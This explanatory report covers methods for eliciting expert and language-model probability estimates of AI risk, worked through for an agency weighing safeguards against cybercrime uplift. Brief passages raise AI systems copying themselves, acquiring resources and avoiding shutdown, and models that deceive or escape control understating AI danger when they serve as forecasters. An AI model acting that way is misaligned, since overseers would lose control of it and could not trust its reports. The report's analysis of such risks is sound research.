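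The answer format may have raised the figures further. Each Delphi expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert who had no idea and spread the points evenly would give catastrophe 20%, and the averages for the four most severe risks ran from 16.6% to 21.5%. The closeness to 20% may be a coincidence, because the average severity for those risks was about 3.5 out of 5, whereas an even spread would give 3. Even so, an expert who agreed with LEAP's 0.3% but answered in whole points had to choose between zero and 1%. The Delphi figures are also means, while the others are medians. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, the mean was more than three times the median.

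Who sits on the panel also matters. In the tournament, AI experts and superforecasters answered the same question in the same format, and the experts' median was 35 times higher for 2030 and nearly six times higher for 2100. Participants who discussed the results online suggested recruitment as an explanation. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI extinction is common in that movement. Roughly half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

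The Delphi team invited 826 experts by email, and 163 of them completed the survey. The team found the other participants through open self-nomination and professional networks. Each expert rated only risks in their own field. Saeri and colleagues accept that volunteers for such a study may be more worried than their peers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* provides an extreme case of self-selection. Among 89 people who attended a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the median estimate of existential risk from unimpeded AI development was 70%.

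Definitions could account for a factor of about 50 and the use of means for a factor of about three. Together these would more than cover the seventyfold gap, even before allowing for recruitment or the points format. The factors overlap and come from different surveys, so they can't reliably be used to convert one panel's figure into the other's. But the two panels may disagree about the world much less than their headline figures suggest. Testing this would require giving both panels the same question.

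Saeri and colleagues warn against using the Delphi figures to calculate the chance of at least one catastrophe as if the catastrophes were independent. For 18 catastrophes with a 10% chance each, that calculation would give 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. They object because they never asked for the joint probability and the catastrophes are probably correlated. For instance, one large AI-enabled attack could count under several of the 24 headings.

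### Disagreement that survives discussion

Some of the disagreement between specialists and superforecasters is real. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion in the tournament, which rewarded good arguments. Perhaps the two groups hadn't tried hard enough, since they had dozens of questions to answer and mostly exchanged written comments.

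The institute tested that explanation in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). Over eight weeks, the participants read, argued online and held video calls about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

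The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them cited the attention AI risk had received from politicians and the public since GPT-4's release, which was unrelated to the sceptics' arguments. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why the groups still disagreed.

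The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated, while the concerned group's best questions were mostly about progress in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Evidence that persuaded one side would therefore often fail to persuade the other.

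Both groups gave around a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. They disagreed about what would follow and how soon. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force that shapes the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Over the next thousand years, the groups gave similar chances of a very bad outcome from AI, 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many species that died out after humans, who were more intelligent, arrived.

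The project had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it cannot show how AI experts in general would respond to discussion. It does suggest that, on a question with no track record, discussion will clear up misreadings but may leave two groups whose estimates differ more than a hundredfold. In that case, a report should give both estimates and the reasons for each, because a single average would hide the disagreement.

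### The case against extinction probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't rely on extinction probabilities at all to justify public policy. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises LEAP and co-wrote its white paper.

The first argument is about legitimacy. A government that limits people's freedom owes them reasons, especially when the limits burden some people more than others, as restrictions on the open release of AI models would. A probability does not justify a restriction by itself, so the forecaster has to explain where it came from. A government that declines to act also owes reasons to the people it leaves exposed, but those reasons need not include a numerical estimate.

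However, replacing numbers with words can make matters worse. The political scientist Friedman recounts that before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%. They wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance", which he took to mean that the odds were favourable.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability only with past cases, a theory or subjective judgement. Past cases work for car insurers, who have records of millions of similar drivers. For human extinction from AI, people have proposed comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these is evidence about whether superintelligent AI is possible or whether humans would lose control of it.

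The economist and columnist Tim Harford, although a critic of extinction estimates, argues in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) that we might learn something about larger risks from smaller losses of money and life, which can be observed. Seismologists do this with earthquakes, because large and small ones follow a regular pattern. Nobody has established such a pattern for harm from AI, and a wave of fraud may have little in common with a loss of control. Harford's point is most convincing for larger versions of harms that already happen.

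Narayanan and Kapoor accept that theory helps scientists estimate the chance of a civilisation-ending asteroid impact, because the system is purely physical. AI has no comparable theory. Some forecasters try to supply one by splitting the argument into steps. Hadshar cites the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who considered four claims about AI systems that can plan and act:

- It will become possible and affordable to build them by 2070 (65%).
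- There will be strong incentives to do so (80%).
- Safe versions will be much harder to build than superficially attractive unsafe ones (40%).
- Some of those in use will seek power in ways that cause enormous damage (65%).

Each percentage assumes that the earlier claims are true, and multiplying them gives about 14%. This breakdown is more useful than the 14% alone because readers can see which step they reject. But each percentage is still a judgement, so Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for a justification applies to all four.

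That leaves subjective judgement, which they think makes vague intuitions look like measurements. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) defend the effort in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. They expect the value in lives saved to be massive even if better methods yield only modest gains, and only for forecasts one to five years ahead. This is a good reason to fund short-range forecasts, which people can check, but it doesn't support any particular number for 2100.

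A participant in the adversarial collaboration suggested that precision may not matter, because governments should respond in the same way to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity will die as to a 25% chance. A policymaker could then act without knowing which camp is right, but only if someone can justify a lower limit on the probability. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.0001%, or one in a million, and few governments would respond to that as they would to a 25% chance. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that anyone can justify a lower limit.

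Their argument is persuasive about extinction, because no panel so far has produced a probability that could justify a costly restriction by itself. It is much less persuasive about the agency's question on cybercrime, which has past cases.

### Belief and plausibility

Lohn also thinks that a single probability is a poor way to express existential risk, and he proposes using two numbers instead, a Belief and a Plausibility. He separates randomness, such as which face of a die will land upwards, from ignorance, such as not knowing what is printed on the faces. Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the Belief that a roll will show a star is 1/6. At most four sides could have stars, so the Plausibility is 4/6. Someone who had to give one probability might say 1/3, the share of stars among the sides they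 had seen. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from the three unseen sides.

For AI risk, Lohn suggests that experts divide 100% among three answers: certainty that the catastrophe will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. Belief is the first share, and plausibility is the first and third combined. He uses the example of two experts who would both say 25% to show how much a single probability can leave out.

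| | Certain it will happen | Certain it won't | Ignorance | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with no ignorance | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| Expert with almost no evidence | 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 0.1% | 99.7% |

The second expert has little evidence, but it splits one to three, which also gives 25% when the expert's ignorance is left out of the calculation. A policymaker who heard only "25%" from both experts would not know that the first had a firm view and the second had almost no evidence.

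An analyst can also discount an expert's answer. Suppose an expert is 20% certain there will be a catastrophe and 80% certain there won't, and the analyst considers the expert 30% reliable on the subject. The analyst multiplies both figures by 0.3, which leaves 6% for a catastrophe and 24% for no catastrophe, and counts the remaining 70% as ignorance.

The agency could adopt the simplest part of this with little effort. Lohn recommends that policymakers also ask, about any risk, how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. To use invented numbers, a panel member might answer 15% and 55% for the cyberattack, leaving 30% for ignorance. More case files or a better trial could reduce that 30%. For extinction, the same person might put nearly everything under ignorance, and the deputy director would learn more from that than from a confident-looking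 estimate of 2%.

The three shares are still subjective, so they don't meet Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for a justification. They also don't tell a government what to do when Belief is close to zero and Plausibility is close to one. It might wait until the damage had begun if it acted only on Belief, but it would have to guard against every danger that nobody had ruled out if it acted on Plausibility.

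## Decisions that cannot wait for better evidence

The agency could require the safeguards, waive them, or postpone its decision until it knows more. The trial with 60 volunteers might just fit into the eight weeks the agency has. A larger trial, with several hundred volunteers and more realistic company networks, would take about three months.

Decision analysts work out whether such a wait is worthwhile by estimating the "value of information", which is how much learning something before making a decision is expected to improve that decision. The agency should wait for a test only if this value is greater than the harm from the delay plus the cost of the test.

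### What a test is worth to the agency

The numbers in this example are invented. "Harm" means a damaging attack in the next year that would not have happened without the model. The harm would cost 100 units, and a year of safeguards costs 10. For simplicity, the safeguards prevent the harm completely, so they are worth their cost if the chance of harm is above 10%.

The panel is unsure whether the model's help in tests carries over to well-defended targets. It puts the chance of harm at 38% if the help carries over and 2% if it doesn't. It considers the two cases equally likely, so the average chance is 20%. Without safeguards, the expected cost is 20% of 100, or 20. Requiring safeguards costs 10, so an agency that had to choose today would require them.

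Suppose a perfect test could tell the agency which of the two chances is correct. If the chance is 38%, the agency requires the safeguards and pays 10. If it is 2%, the agency waives them and accepts an expected cost of 2. Before the test, each result is equally likely, so the average cost is (10 + 2) / 2 = 6. That is 4 less than the cost of acting now, so no test of this question could be worth more than 4.

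An imperfect test is worth less, often much less. Suppose the test is right 80% of the time. After a reassuring result, there is still a 20% chance that the higher figure is correct, so the chance of harm is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 38% = 9.2%. The agency would waive the safeguards, but its expected cost would be 9.2, barely below the 10 that the safeguards cost. After a worrying result, it would keep the safeguards at a cost of 10. The average is 9.6, so the test is worth only 0.4, a tenth of what a perfect test is worth. If the test is right less than about 78% of the time, it is worth nothing, because the chance of harm stays above 10% even after a reassuring result.

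The larger trial would be far from perfect, because breaking into a simulated network is only one part of a damaging attack.

The value of a test also depends on how far apart the panel's two figures are and whether they lie on opposite sides of the 10% threshold.

| Two equally likely chances of harm | Cost without safeguards | Cost with safeguards | Average cost after a perfect test | Most a test is worth |
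|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% or 38% | 20 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 12% or 28% | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 1% or 5% | 3 | 10 | 3 | 0 |

The average chance of harm is 20% in both of the first two rows, but a test is worth up to 4 in one and nothing in the other. It is worth nothing where the chance is either 12% or 28%, because the agency would require the safeguards whatever the test found. The deputy director couldn't tell these cases apart if the panel reported only its average, which is a practical reason to ask experts for their uncertainty as well as a best guess.

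### Acting first and testing later

The calculation so far leaves out the three months of waiting, when criminals can use the model if it is sold without safeguards. Suppose that the expected harm and the cost of the safeguards both build up evenly over the year, and that the test is perfect and free.

| Plan | Cost of first three months | Cost of remaining nine months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
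| Require safeguards for the year, without a test | 2.5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Release without safeguards, then decide on the test result | 5 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| Require safeguards, then decide on the test result | 2.5 | 4.5 | 7 |

Waiting without safeguards is only slightly better than never testing. If the perfect test took longer than about 15 weeks, waiting for it would be worse than requiring the safeguards for the whole year. With a test that is right 90% of the time, the limit is about nine weeks, so the larger trial would be too slow.

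The best of the three plans is to require the safeguards immediately and test while they are in place. The decision is reversible, so the agency can drop the identity checks and extra monitoring if the result is reassuring. This plan leads to at most three months of unnecessary safeguards and never exposes the agency to the 38% risk.

The advantage shrinks if much of the money can't be recovered. If half the cost of the safeguards were for setting them up, the third plan would cost 8.9 instead of 7. Officials may also be reluctant to take responsibility for removing a safeguard they have imposed. The agency could address this by giving the requirement an expiry date, so that keeping it takes a new decision.

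Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), anyone can keep a copy, so the release can't be reversed. Testing the model after its release can't prevent criminals from getting it. The agency therefore has a stronger reason to delay such a release until the test is finished, although users lose the benefits of the model in the meantime.

### How long the methods take

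Expert panels take time, as tests do. According to *Scalable Delphi*, a three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months, and each expert may charge several hundred dollars an hour. NUREG-1150, the study of five nuclear plants, took several years, involved several hundred experts and covered hundreds of quantities.

*Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation (EKE)* (Sahlin, Álvarez Sánchez et al., 2024) describes a "semi-formal" method that working groups at the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) use frequently. The method is a reduced version of protocols such as SHELF. The experts are members of a working group that is already preparing a scientific opinion, and they may express their uncertainty with approximate probabilities.

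Most of the semi-formal method's saving probably comes from having the experts and much of the evidence in place already. The method doesn't require less skill, since EFSA's course on it lasted 16 hours, as long as each of its courses on the Delphi, Cooke and Sheffield protocols. However, an existing group may lack an important kind of expertise, and its members may already have settled on a shared view. The agency has no such group, although a police cybercrime unit or a national incident response team might have one.

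A remote IDEA exercise has no fixed length. In the invented case, the facilitator plans six weeks:

- two weeks to write and try out the questions while recruiting the panel;
- one week for reading the evidence and giving first estimates;
- one week for discussion by video;
- one week for second estimates and follow-up questions;
- one week for analysis.

The plan leaves two weeks for late replies and for the deputy director to decide. It leaves no time for a second attempt if the questions turn out to be badly worded.

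Direct evidence isn't always slower. Active Site's trial gave novices eight weeks in the laboratory, though planning and recruitment took extra time. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside the AI company Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up its research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They concluded that progress there was, very roughly, twice as fast as in previous years. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. More time would not have solved that problem, but a legal right of access might.

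### How quickly an estimate ages

The technology changes while a panel is working. METR measures progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with a little over six months from 2019 to 2025.

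If the current pace continues, the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, so it grows by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) in t months. The table applies this formula to each method. The durations marked "assumed" are invented for planning.

| Method | Duration | Growth in time horizon meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-formal exercise in an existing group | 2 weeks (assumed) | 1.1 times |
| Remote IDEA exercise | 6 weeks (assumed) | 1.3 times |
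| Uplift study, laboratory phase only | 8 weeks | 1.4 times |
| Three-round Delphi | 3–4 months | 1.8–2.2 times |
| Full elicitation, by EPA's estimate | 8 months to 2 years | 5–100 times |
| A study as long as NUREG-1150 | Several years | Over 100 times |

The last two rows are not forecasts, because a trend this fast may not last for years. But they do show that the nuclear industry's timetable is too slow for AI. A reactor changes little during a two-year elicitation, but the AI models under study would be obsolete before it ended.

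Publication adds further delay. The MIT and Queensland team ran its three Delphi rounds in late 2025, and the results came out in June 2026, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. At the current pace, time horizons more than double in that gap of at least five months.

A longer time horizon doesn't translate directly into more risk. For example, Active Site's novices gained nothing measurable from models that beat expert virologists on a written test. Progress is also uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Across types of work, success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some kinds of code. How quickly an estimate goes out of date can therefore depend on which skill it relies on.

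Progress can also lower the estimate. If criminals can soon get the same help from other models, the baseline rises and the uplift from the agency's model falls. The agency would then have less reason to restrict that model, even though the total danger had grown.

Forecasters can also overreact to new results. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. The longest measured at the time was about five hours. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. In March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already felt much too conservative. But the 95% interval for METR's estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

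In November, Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, close to Cotra's original median. The two sets of tasks aren't directly comparable, so her forecast may still have been too low for the old set. But a new measurement with such a wide interval is a reason to check an estimate, not necessarily to replace it.

### What can be shortened, and when to repeat

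Recruitment is the easiest step to shorten. A government could keep a standing panel whose members have already signed contracts, declared conflicts of interest and practised with calibration questions. LEAP, whose members forecast every month, works in much the same way. Remote meetings save travel time, and the analyst can write and test the calculations before any answers arrive.

The agency can also ask experts fewer questions. EFSA's guidance reserves formal elicitation for the most important quantities, which value-of-information analysis helps to identify. The agency can use rough estimates for the rest.

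Other steps need their full time. Somebody has to write the questions and test them on someone outside the panel, because careful answers to an ambiguous question are of little use. Experts need time to read the evidence and estimate alone, and they need to hear one another's reasons before they revise. An agency that drops these steps will finish sooner, but it will have run something close to an ordinary committee or poll.

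In an uplift study, researchers also can't shorten the time participants spend on the task. A trial that gives volunteers two days can't show what a criminal group would achieve in two months. Recruiting fewer volunteers saves time but makes the test less accurate, and in the agency's example a test that is right less than 78% of the time is worth nothing.

Organisers can keep estimates useful for longer by asking experts for a separate estimate at each of several levels of AI capability. These conditional estimates remain useful as models advance from one level to the next, whereas an estimate for "the best model available" is out of date as soon as a better one appears. The 2025 study of biological risk found that a capability can arrive without the wider changes experts associated with it, so even conditional estimates need checking.

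Jackson and colleagues point out that analysts can update a risk model as new evidence arrives from benchmarks, red-team exercises and incidents. The agency could turn this into a list of triggers and agree on it before the panel meets:

- The developer releases a new version or gives the model new tools, and its abilities exceed those the panel assumed.
- A red team or a criminal finds a reliable way around the safeguards.
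- Investigators confirm a serious attack in which the model contributed.
- A trial produces a result outside the range that the panel expected.
- Criminals gain free access to another model with similar abilities.
- Six months pass without any of these events.

The choice of six months is a judgement. At the current pace, time horizons would roughly triple in that time, which seems like enough change to justify another look even if nobody has reported anything alarming.

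When a trigger occurs, the statistician should first check quickly whether the news could move the estimate across the 10% threshold. If the panel's figures were 12% and 28%, a report of another successful attack would not change the decision, but a trial in which the model gave no help might. If the news could change the decision, the agency needs to repeat only the affected questions.

### Panels of language models

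Replacing the human experts with language models would remove most of the waiting. *Scalable Delphi*, by Tobias Lorenz and Mario Fritz of the CISPA research centre in Germany, tests this idea in detail. They give one language model five expert personas. For cybersecurity, these are a defender, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer.

Each persona receives the same evidence and gives an estimate, a plausible range and written reasons. The process then follows the Delphi method, and the model also acts as mediator by summarising each round. A human has to specify the question and the evidence, and the rest is automatic.

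The panel's answers are hard to check because nobody knows the true chance that a criminal group will succeed. Lorenz and Fritz therefore used questions that they considered similar but that had known answers. For each AI agent on three cybersecurity benchmarks, they hid the agent's score, showed the panel the other agents' scores and asked the panel to predict the missing one.

With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.91 to 0.98, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points when using the other agents' average score as the prediction.

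These are good results on a fairly easy version of the agency's problem. Most of the accuracy came from knowing the names of the agents, and descriptions of the benchmarks barely helped. The panel was mainly judging how capable well-known AI systems are, which is different from judging how criminals behave. On one benchmark, the correlation was only 0.71 within a single type of task, because part of the overall correlation came from knowing that some types were harder. On the largest benchmark, the error was greatest for agents that did better than any the panel had seen, and a regulator faces the same problem when assessing a new model that is better than its predecessors.

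Lorenz and Fritz also reproduced three studies that had used human experts, two on cybersecurity and one on melting ice sheets. One of the cybersecurity studies had two human panels. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from the first panel's by an average of 5 points and Claude Opus 4.1's by 12.8, while the two panels differed from each other by 16.6. Agreement was closest near known baselines, such as the success rate of criminals without AI, and worse for open-ended counts, such as the number of attackers, and for highly capable future models.

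For the ice sheets, the gap was large even by 2050. Under strong warming, the human experts' median for sea-level rise by then was 120 millimetres, while both language models gave about 65. By 2300, one model's median was 2.6 times the other's. The human study was also published before the models' training ended, so their training data may have included its results. Even agreement with experts doesn't prove accuracy, as the virologists' forecasts of Active Site's trial showed.

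### Five personas are not five experts

The simulated panels were much worse at expressing uncertainty than at giving a central estimate. Their plausible ranges contained the true benchmark score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

Agreement between the personas is also misleading. In one cybersecurity study, different personas on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points in the first round and 0.5 points after the mediator's summary. The same persona on two different models differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 afterwards. The choice of model therefore mattered more than the choice of persona, and discussion removed most of the disagreement between personas without making the answer any more certain.

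When five simulated experts come within half a point of one another, their agreement does not settle the question for a deputy director, because consulting them is closer to asking one person five times. Lorenz and Fritz recommend looking instead at the spread in the first round and at the disagreement between different models.

The main advantage of such a panel is that an analyst can run it again cheaply. When Lorenz and Fritz added ice-sheet observations from after 2018, GPT-5.1's median estimates fell by 11% to 28%. The analyst can also remove one piece of evidence to see how much it mattered, which is hard with human experts because they can't forget what they have read. The written reasoning also helped the researchers find a question about ransom payments that most of the personas had misread.

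### A dashboard that updates every week

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) uses language models to forecast catastrophic risk. The institute launched this public dashboard in September 2026 and updates it weekly. Each of four models searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short explanation. Unlike Delphi panellists, the models don't see one another's answers. The headline figure is the median of the four.

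AIRO's models at launch were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. Its questions cover periods from six months to the end of the century and several levels of harm. In AIRO's first forecasts, the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within 12 months was 0.01%. The median forecast for 2050 was 6%, with the four models ranging from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra).

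The institute also asks how the risk would change if AI advanced faster than expected. Each model forecast the best score on a general index of AI capability six months ahead. With the score assumed to be at the 75th percentile of each model's own forecast, the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high. A human panel would have to do a great deal of work to answer such questions every week.

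According to the Forecasting Research Institute, an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark in July 2026. This is a good reason to take such models seriously on questions that will be settled within months. It is much weaker evidence about their forecasts for 2050, because a benchmark can score only forecasts whose outcomes are known. Using four models is better than using four personas, but OpenAI and Anthropic made all four models. The models may also find the same published forecasts online, including LEAP's, so AIRO and human panels aren't fully independent sources. The institute presents automated forecasts as a supplement to human elicitation.

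### Models as judges of their own risks

One objection is that these models would be judging the risks of systems like themselves. Organisers normally ask human experts to declare conflicts of interest. A language model can't usefully do so, and its developer may have a financial interest in reassuring answers. Even if nobody intends to mislead, training could make a model systematically underestimate or overestimate the risks of AI. If models with similar training share this error, taking their median would not remove it.

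The objection is most serious for the risk that AI systems might deceive people or escape their control. A model with these tendencies might also understate the danger, so its estimate would be least reliable when a warning mattered most. Good performance on ordinary forecasting questions couldn't rule this out, because the model would have no reason to distort those answers.

There is no clear sign so far that models understate the risks of AI. AIRO's estimate of a 6% chance of catastrophe by 2050 is three times LEAP's 2%. In the cybersecurity study with two human panels, Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher risk estimates than either panel. But these comparisons only show that the models' estimates weren't lower than the experts', which may be wrong in either direction.

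Human panels have a similar weakness when they include employees of AI companies. Excluding everyone with a conflict of interest could remove most of the people who know the newest systems. When the agency consults a model, it can at least choose a different one, repeat the question with altered evidence and compare the answers.

The objection is weaker for the agency's question, which is mostly about how human criminals choose targets and how often they fail. The agency should still exclude the model it is assessing and any other model from the same developer, use models from several other companies, and have its statistician read those models' reasons.

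The agency could rehearse with such a panel in the first week, which might expose unclear questions before the human experts see them. It should withhold the simulated estimates from the experts until they have given their own. After the decision, the statistician could rerun the simulated panel whenever one of the triggers occurs, and call the human experts back if the new estimate falls on the other side of 10%.

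## Breaking a risk into questions experts can answer

A panel member who estimates the yearly chance of a damaging attack directly has to consider how often criminal groups attack, how they get in, what stops them and where the model helps, all at once. Decomposition means splitting such a question into smaller quantities, estimating each separately and recombining the estimates.

The agency's statistician does this in four steps:

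1. Choose one scenario that specifies who attacks whom, and how. "Cybercrime" is too broad, but "a moderately skilled group shuts down a mid-sized company's systems and demands money" is narrow enough.
2. Draw the chain from cause to harm. The group has to get into the network, take control of it, and shut systems down before anyone stops it.
3. Fill in whatever records and tests already show.
4. Ask the panel for the rest.

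Police files and insurance claims give rough figures for the number of groups, their attempts and the damage from a typical attack. If the trial with 60 volunteers gives the invented result above, the estimated chance of getting in is 30% without the model and 50% with it. The panel lowers these to 25% and 40%, because nobody monitored the simulated network for intruders. No test covers the other two steps, so the panel estimates them from case files.

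The statistician then combines the quantities:

expected yearly harm = actors × attempts per actor × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ × harm per success

Each p is the conditional probability that a step succeeds if all the earlier ones have. The numbers below are invented.

| Quantity | Without the model | With the model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active groups | 40 | 50 | 1.25 |
| Attempts per group per year | 4 | 6 | 1.5 |
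| Chance of getting in | 25% | 40% | 1.6 |
| Chance of then taking control | 50% | 60% | 1.2 |
| Chance of then shutting systems down | 20% | 25% | 1.25 |
| Damage per successful attack | $2 million | $2.5 million | 1.25 |
| **Successful attacks per year** | 4 | 18 | 4.5 |
| **Expected yearly harm** | $8 million | $45 million | 5.6 |

Because the increases multiply, the expected harm is more than five times as high even though no single quantity rises by more than 60%. A panel member asked only about the total could easily miss this effect.

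The agency can use the same numbers to answer its question about a single group. Each attempt has a 25% × 50% × 20% = 2.5% chance of success without the model and a 6% chance with it. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in a year is 1 − 0.975⁴, or about 10%, without the model and 1 − 0.94⁶, or about 31%, with it. This uplift of 21 percentage points would be enough for the agency to require the safeguards.

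### SaferAI's method

The research organisation SaferAI has developed the most detailed version of this procedure for AI, described in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack. Later papers cite that study under the name of a co-author, Steve Barrett.

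SaferAI built its scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack, which gave 560 combinations. It cut these to nine by dropping unrealistic ones and favouring attacks that are already common. It took the steps of each attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 "tactics", and kept a tactic only if failing at it would end the attack.

**Baseline.** The researchers estimate every quantity for attackers who get no useful help from AI, using past frequencies, case studies and incident reports. A cybersecurity expert then reviews the estimates. To test whether this review catches mistakes, the researchers falsified three of the 12 probabilities one expert had to check, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. The test involved only one reviewer, and the underlying data remain poor because attackers rarely publicise their failures.

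The researchers then need an indicator, which is a measurement that shows how capable an AI model is. They use benchmarks because uplift studies and red-teaming are expensive and each result applies to one model. A benchmark qualifies only if the best models score well below the maximum, specialists accept it, its tasks resemble the steps of the attack, and the tasks can be ranked by difficulty. Murray and co-authors looked at more than 20 benchmarks and chose Cybench, which has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws from programmes that reward people for finding them.

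To estimate uplift, experts give a value for each quantity at about five levels of AI capability. As in the malware study described earlier, each level is defined by the hardest benchmark task a model can reliably solve. The answers form a curve relating benchmark performance to, for example, the chance of getting into a network. When a new model comes out, an analyst can read its value off the curve without consulting the experts again. The researchers skip probabilities whose baseline is already at least 85%, since AI can't raise them much.

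**Distributions.** For every quantity, each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two. The analyst fits a curve to these answers. For probabilities, SaferAI uses the beta distribution, which can't go below 0 or above 1. For counts and sums of money it uses a relative called the PERT distribution, whose mean is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

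If the number of groups is between 20 and 90 and most likely 40, the mean is 45. Multiplying everyone's best guesses would therefore give too low a total when the range extends further above the best guess than below it, as it often does for counts and damages.

In a **Monte Carlo simulation**, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's distributions, and puts the values into the formula. It repeats this thousands of times. If 1,000 of 10,000 runs give a yearly harm above $100 million, the estimated chance of exceeding that figure is 10%. All the values in a run come from the same expert because someone who thinks AI helps a lot with one step probably thinks it helps with others, and mixing experts within a run would lose that pattern.

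The spread of the results shows only how unsure the experts are about average harm. Because it leaves out how much harm varies from year to year, the method probably understates the chance of an exceptionally bad year. SaferAI recommends a separate model for such extremes.

### One step and two panels

SaferAI's pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tested the uplift stage on the malware step alone. In the scenario, a criminal group has already tricked its way into a large American company. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%, and the experts estimated its chance with AI for five Cybench tasks.

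The exercise was a two-hour online workshop, with 15 minutes for each task. SaferAI invited 20 experts. Seven answered every question, and SaferAI then excluded two who had misunderstood the questions. The participants worked in two groups, each with members from the public and private sectors. The averages below come from their published second estimates.

| Hardest task the AI model can solve | Fastest human team's time | Group A | Group B | Gap in points |
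|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 1 |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 14 |
| Unbreakable | 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 9 |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 25 |
| Frog WAF | 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 34 |

The average gap is 16.6 percentage points, which *Scalable Delphi* uses as a benchmark for its simulated panels. For the hardest task, Group A expected an uplift of 47 points and Group B only 13. An agency with a threshold between those two would have made opposite decisions depending on which group it consulted.

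Group A argued that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that can solve hard problems would help them greatly. Group B replied, in effect, that competition tasks are isolated puzzles, unlike messy real operations, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. One member of Group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to think less about how hard a task was and more about whether it resembled a real network.

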